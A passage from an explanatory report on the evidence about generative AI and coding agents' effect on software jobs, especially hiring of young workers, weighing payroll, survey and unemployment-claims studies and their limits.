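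Baird and colleagues work for LinkedIn and GitHub, which Microsoft owns, so both Copilot studies have a connection to the company that sells it. Bias toward Microsoft therefore can't easily explain the disagreement. The evidence for a fall in junior coding jobs at adopting firms is stronger than the evidence for a rise, because the better natural experiment shows a fall, as does a study that measures adoption differently.

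Evidence from Scandinavia is mixed. A Swedish study by Lodefalk (2026), described by Hosseini and Lichtinger, compared occupations within the same employers. It found that since ChatGPT's release, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 5.5% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. But the study measured what AI could do in each job, not whether the employer had adopted it. Meng and Chen (2026) report in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* that the decline in young workers' employment in Denmark was not concentrated in workplaces that encouraged AI use. If adoption were causing the decline, one would expect it to be worse in those workplaces.

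### What coding agents could change

All three studies in the table end before coding agents were common in large firms. During the period Raymond and Dillon cover, Copilot mainly completed lines of code and answered questions. Anthropic began selling Claude Code to enterprises in August 2025, and Cursor's enterprise version followed in October.

Agents could make hiring fall further or extend the decline to experienced engineers. Carpanelli expects them to shift demand toward senior engineers who can specify and review work, and away from the routine tasks that junior engineers used to learn from. Carpanelli also says the finding of increased hiring "deserves a fresh look with new data".

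Hiring could also recover. Raymond and Dillon point out that some firms may have cut back because they expected more from AI than it delivered, and that firms with too few junior engineers now may run short of senior ones later. Smaller and younger firms, which their study mostly leaves out, might respond to cheaper software by building and hiring more.

Researchers could use contract reviews to study agents in the same way, since software companies often sell new products to existing customers then. But the fall in hiring after firms adopted Copilot took most of a year to appear. A firm that bought Claude Code in August 2025 would not have had it for a full year until August 2026, so comparable results for agents could hardly have appeared yet.

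## What has happened to software workers across the wider labour market?

Raymond and Dillon point out that people whom large AI-adopting firms no longer hire may find work at smaller employers or in other technical occupations, which could be an offset in the third sense. The number of US coding jobs has kept growing since ChatGPT's release, but by about 1% a year, compared with nearly 5% before, and people in their early twenties have fared worst.

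### Programmers, developers and other coders

US statistics treat computer programmers and software developers as separate occupations. Programmers mostly write and test code to someone else's design, while developers also decide how the software should work. Crane and Soto (2026), in *AI and Coder Employment*, checked how developers describe their own duties and concluded that they do a great deal of coding, although the government's list of typical developer tasks, which includes designing software and meeting clients, gives the impression that they code only a little.

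In 2022 the US had roughly 450,000 programmer jobs (about 0.3% of all jobs) and 2.2 million developer jobs (1.4%). A headline about "programmers" may therefore cover only about a sixth of the two groups combined. The number of programmers can also fall because employers have started calling them developers.

Crane and Soto, economists at the Federal Reserve, avoid this problem by grouping the occupations in which programming matters most. The group, which they call "coders", includes web developers, database administrators and some scientists. It made up 3.7% of US employment in 2022, or about 5.8 million people. The counts come from the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey used to calculate the official unemployment rate, and run to early 2026.

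| Growth in coder jobs per year | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | After, leaving out 2022 and 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All industries | 4.9% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Industries with the most coders | 6.1% | −0.1% | 2.2% |
| Other industries | 3.9% | 1.9% | 0.9% |

The industries with the most coders, such as software publishing and IT contracting, are those where coders make up more than a tenth of the staff. Every column shows that growth slowed everywhere. The middle column suggests that coders now find new jobs mainly outside the technology industry, but that isn't a safe conclusion because the last column suggests the opposite.

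Job openings for software developers on the website Indeed fell by more than half over 2022 and 2023. Crane and Soto report that openings stayed mostly flat from 2024 and had recently risen slightly. The fall started from the peak of a hiring boom, so it looks larger than it would if measured from 2019.

Bessen's figures for output and productivity imply that the number of software developers grew by about 3% a year from 2022 to 2025. If that is right, and the total number of coders grew by only 1%, employment in the other coding occupations must have grown very slowly or shrunk.

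### Are half a million coding jobs missing?

Some of the slowdown could have come from weak growth in the industries that employ coders. To allow for this, Crane and Soto calculate how many coders there would be if coders had stayed the same share of each industry's workforce. For example, if half of all coders work for banks, whose staff grows by 4%, and half for IT contractors, whose staff grows by 2%, the calculation gives 3% growth in the number of coders. If the actual number grows more slowly, employers are using fewer coders relative to their other staff.

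After ChatGPT's release, growth in coder jobs relative to this benchmark was 3.2 percentage points a year lower than before. The whole slowdown was 3.9 points, so weak growth in particular industries explains less than a fifth of it. Crane and Soto estimate that, over three years, the rest adds up to roughly 500,000 fewer coder jobs than there would otherwise have been.

Crane and Soto don't conclude that AI eliminated half a million jobs. Many of the people who would have filled them probably work in other occupations, some of which may now use coding skills more than they used to. Crane and Soto apply the same method to bank tellers, whose numbers stayed flat from about 1980 as cash machines spread. If tellers had kept their share of the banking workforce, their numbers would have grown dramatically. By this measure, hundreds of thousands of jobs can be missing without mass layoffs.

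But the estimate is fragile. About half of the results lose statistical significance when Crane and Soto make their group of coders a quarter larger or smaller. The benchmark also seems to grow too fast, since even before ChatGPT the occupations least exposed to AI fell behind it by nearly 4% a year. This is a limited problem because the estimate depends on the change after 2022, and those occupations show little change in most tests.

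The timing is also unclear. The gap widened mainly from the middle of 2024, which would fit a gradual response to AI, but a formal test puts the break in June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The tax rule on software development took effect that year and could have affected coders more than their colleagues. Employment in the industries with the most coders is also about on its pre-pandemic trend, so part of the slowdown may be a return to normal after over-hiring.

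### Where young workers lost jobs and where they gained them

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that early-career workers have fared worst. The August 2026 revision of their study follows a fixed set of firms that use the payroll company ADP and together had 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month from January 2021 to June 2026. The researchers sort occupations into fifths by how many of their tasks language models could affect.

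Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. This left young people's employment in the exposed occupations 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. A year earlier, the gap was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

Software developers follow this pattern. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the payroll figures monthly, showed in July 2026 that employment had fallen sharply among developers aged 22 to 25, fallen modestly among the next-youngest groups, and grown among all older groups. An experienced engineer who loses a job at Microsoft is therefore, unlike a new graduate, looking for work in an age group where employment is growing.

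For the third sense of "offset", it matters whether other jobs made up for the loss. The next table shows how each group of occupations contributed to the change in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds.

| Occupations | Share of the age group's jobs in 2022 | Change in employment | Effect on the age group's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed fifths | 57% | −11% | −6 points |
| Three least exposed fifths | 43% | +10% | +4 points |
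| All | 100% | −2% | −2 points |

Growth in less exposed jobs offset about two-thirds of the loss. The age group still ended with slightly fewer jobs, while total employment at these firms rose by 6%. The new jobs may also be very different from those lost. The dashboard's examples of less exposed work are stock clerks and home health aides, neither of which is comparable to software engineering in pay or skills. Among home health aides, the youngest workers gained most.

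Few young people seem to have moved between occupations that are more and less exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that such switching hardly changed, and that separations didn't rise among exposed young workers relative to others. Firms hired fewer young workers into exposed jobs, so the people who lost out are mostly those who would have started in these jobs and have instead taken other work or none.

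### How much of the 19% gap is due to AI?

The most serious objection concerns education, because adjusting for it halves the estimated gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, from 18 percentage points to 9. Graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any occupation in the least exposed fifth, so there are almost no unexposed graduate jobs to compare with exposed ones. That makes it hard to tell whether the adjustment corrects a mistake or hides part of AI's effect.

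Adjusting instead for remote work, which may make firms less willing to train juniors, reduces the estimated fall only to 15 points. Adjusting for education, interest rates and remote work together reduces it to 8 points. The interval around that estimate runs from a 19-point fall to a 3-point rise, so the result is consistent with a large effect or none.

The study's headline figure is also now calculated differently. Earlier versions reported declines of 13% and 16% after adjusting for shocks to each firm, while the 19% decline is unadjusted. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the firm-adjusted estimates became less stable when they improved their data.

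Some of the evidence points to AI as a cause. Job losses among young workers are concentrated in occupations where people hand whole tasks to Claude, rather than those where they mostly work alongside it. Higher interest rates would not obviously produce that pattern. Losses are also steepest in the states that use Claude most, though those states may also have more technology firms that over-hired during the pandemic.

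The gap is much smaller in the American Community Survey, which is nationally representative. Between 2022 and 2024, the most exposed fifth fell behind the least exposed by 13 points in the ADP data but by only 2 in the survey, and the interval around the survey estimate includes zero. Changes to the survey's weights explain part of the difference. Young people may also have moved to employers outside the ADP sample, which would be a partial offset in the third sense.

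That explanation seems less likely for software workers. In professional, information and financial services, where many of them work, the two sources show similar gaps, of 23 and 21 points. The difference between the sources comes mostly from education, health care and public administration.

The 12.4% fall among 22- to 24-year-olds in Tucker's *You're (not) Hired* comes from government records that link workers to employers, so it doesn't depend on which firms are ADP customers. Tucker compares industries within states rather than comparing occupations. Even if monetary policy explains a quarter of the fall, AI and other factors would still have to explain about 9 percentage points.

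Tucker also finds that the hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025. But the rate is a share of employment, so it can recover even when fewer people are hired. Suppose an industry employs 1,000 young people and hires 100 each quarter, a rate of 10%. If employment shrinks to 880, hiring 88 people restores the rate to 10%, although 12 fewer people get a job. Earnings growth for young workers in exposed industries slowed only slightly.

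Meng and Chen note that similar relative declines appeared during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009. AI can't have caused those declines, so a weak labour market alone can push young people out of the jobs now most exposed to AI. The US economy was not in a recession this time, but hiring was low.

### Studies that find little or no effect

The Budget Lab at Yale has found no clear decline in employment in occupations more exposed to AI relative to less exposed ones. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic found no clear rise in unemployment in highly exposed jobs by early 2026. In Denmark, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that generative AI had little effect on workers' pay or employment.

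These results don't necessarily conflict with the payroll study, because young workers are a small group. If 8% of the workers in exposed jobs are aged 22 to 25, a 19% shortfall in their number lowers total employment in those jobs by only about 1.5%, which would be easy to miss in a survey of all ages. According to Bhati, Massenkoff and McCrory also found that hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds into exposed jobs had slowed by about 14%.

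Unemployment is an especially poor guide to this kind of loss. In *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, Federal Reserve researchers attribute the decline mainly to fewer people moving straight into work from outside the workforce, rather than to layoffs or unemployed people taking longer to find jobs. A student who graduates into a weak market and stays at university, for example, is not counted as unemployed.

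The Anthropic method can also detect only differences in unemployment of about one percentage point or more. If unemployment in exposed jobs would otherwise have been 3%, about a third more people would have to be out of work before the method could detect the change.

### What the null results can rule out

Meng and Chen test how much displacement could go undetected in results like these. According to the surveys they use, US workers spent 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours using generative AI from late 2024 to mid-2026, which saved them 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours. Each hour of AI use therefore saves about 22 minutes.

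Workers may use the time AI saves to do more, or employers may get the same work from fewer people. If employers used all of that time to reduce employment, 1.4% to 2.2% of all jobs would be lost, or about 2.2 to 3.5 million out of 158 million.

Meng and Chen's figures imply that workers in exposed jobs spend about 13 percentage points more of their time using AI than workers in less exposed jobs. For every 1,000 exposed workers, this extra use is equivalent to 130 people using AI full-time, and it saves the work of 0.36 × 130 ≈ 47 people. If employers cut jobs to match, employment in exposed jobs would fall by about 47 per 1,000 workers relative to less exposed jobs.

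When Meng and Chen redo the Yale comparison with the Current Population Survey, the 95% interval runs from about 50 fewer jobs to 76 more. That range includes both no loss and the 47 jobs that would be lost if employers turned every saved hour into lower employment, so the survey data can't show whether employers cut that many jobs or none.

Meng and Chen express the loss per unit of AI use. The Yale comparison is consistent with a loss of up to 0.39, just above the 0.36 that full conversion would produce. A second comparison, modelled on work by Bharat Chandar, is consistent with a loss of up to 0.45, where full conversion would produce 0.35.

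The first result is so close that small choices in the analysis can change it. One version of the Yale comparison originally ruled out full conversion, but it no longer did so when Meng and Chen increased the number of simulated samples from 499 to almost two million. They also made some choices after seeing the results, and they assume that time spent using AI rises in proportion to an occupation's exposure.

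None of this is evidence that employers converted the savings into job losses. The central estimate is that employment in exposed jobs rose by about 1% relative to other jobs. If every hour of AI use had removed an hour of employment, about 130 of the 1,000 jobs would have gone, a loss far outside the interval.

The Danish figures seem to put a tighter limit on possible job losses. Workers in Denmark report saving about 3% of their hours, and Meng and Chen calculate that the employment results are consistent with job losses equal to at most about a third of the time saved. This assumes that only young workers lose jobs and that people who use AI because their employer encourages it save as much time as other users.

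### What happens to people who lose their jobs

Researchers can use unemployment insurance claims in California to check whether layoffs at technology companies lead to unemployment. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) matches these claims with the AI exposure of claimants' occupations. It found no statewide surge in layoffs from highly exposed jobs by May 2026, although UCLA's *California Launches First-in-the-Nation Tracker on AI and Job Loss* (2026) mentions early signs of disruption. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe one such sign, with suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among exposed workers with college degrees.

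The Californian researchers also looked at six large employers that had announced "AI-driven" mass layoffs between March 2024 and April 2025. After adjusting for normal turnover, they estimated that about 58% of the affected workers claimed unemployment benefits within ten weeks, TechInformed reports. The rest may have found jobs quickly, lived on severance pay, left the state or not bothered to claim.

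Benefit claims don't show what people do next, so the evidence is weakest on what matters most for the third sense. An engineer who finds a better job after a month and one who ends up driving a taxi can each appear as one claim.

Pay data help only a little. Crane and Soto find no break in coders' average wages in 2022, but an engineer who leaves coding for a lower-paid job drops out of that average. Hiring fewer juniors also raises the average, even if nobody gets a pay rise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues avoid part of this problem by looking only at new hires. They find no obvious link between AI exposure and young people's starting pay, but their figures leave out bonuses and shares, which can be a large part of an engineer's pay.

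Graduates in general are having a hard time. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, puts unemployment among new graduates at 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years. More than 40% of recent graduates with jobs are in roles that don't require a degree, the highest share since 2020, according to Entrepreneur's *‘Low Hire, Low Fire’*.

These figures cover graduates in every subject, and software can explain only a small part of the weakness they show. EPI's *Class of 2026* calculates that high-tech industries employ about 5.6% of US workers and finds no large job losses from AI there. The general weakness still matters to computing graduates, because the other jobs they might fall back on are also scarce.

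### Jobs outside the large technology companies

If cheaper software creates work for engineers, some of it should appear at employers that could not previously afford custom programs. Slightly more than half of US coders work outside the industries that employ them most heavily, including about 200,000 at banks. The growth rates in Crane and Soto's data imply that employers outside those industries added between 90,000 and 180,000 coding jobs in the three years after ChatGPT's release. These jobs are probably the closest match for engineers laid off by technology companies.

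However, it is hard to credit AI with these jobs. Coding jobs at these employers grew by 3.9% a year before ChatGPT and by at most 1.9% a year afterwards. If AI had caused a surge in demand by making software cheaper, growth should have sped up. That surge may still come, as Crane and Soto expect savings on existing work to appear before new products and larger markets.

AI companies employ few people. Crane and Soto cite reports from early 2026 that put OpenAI at about 4,000 employees, Anthropic at 2,500 and Google DeepMind at 6,000, and many of those employees don't write code. With a generous allowance for start-ups and for AI teams at companies such as Meta and Microsoft, they estimate a total of at most about 90,000 people, less than 2% of US coders. The companies have grown since, but 90,000 is less than a fifth of the coding jobs that Crane and Soto estimate to be missing. Many jobs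 at AI companies also require specialist research skills that a laid-off web developer is unlikely to have.

Running data centres creates even fewer coding jobs. The data processing and hosting industry had about 160,000 workers in 2022, roughly a third of them coders. If it doubled with the same mix of staff, it would add only about 50,000 coding jobs. Goldman Sachs links a larger number of extra construction jobs to data centres, but these suit electricians better than software testers.

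Start-ups are the hardest to count. Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude firms founded since 2021 from their main sample, which includes few firms with under ten employees. The gap looks similar when they let firms enter and leave the sample, but ADP's customers still tend to be large. A graduate who joins a new five-person company would probably not appear in the data.

Americans have been applying to start businesses at well above the pre-pandemic rate, though very few of those businesses attract venture capital. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite recent evidence that start-ups built around AI have smaller, more technical and more senior teams. Such a company might well hire an engineer with ten years' experience whom Microsoft has laid off, but it has less use for a graduate looking for a first job.
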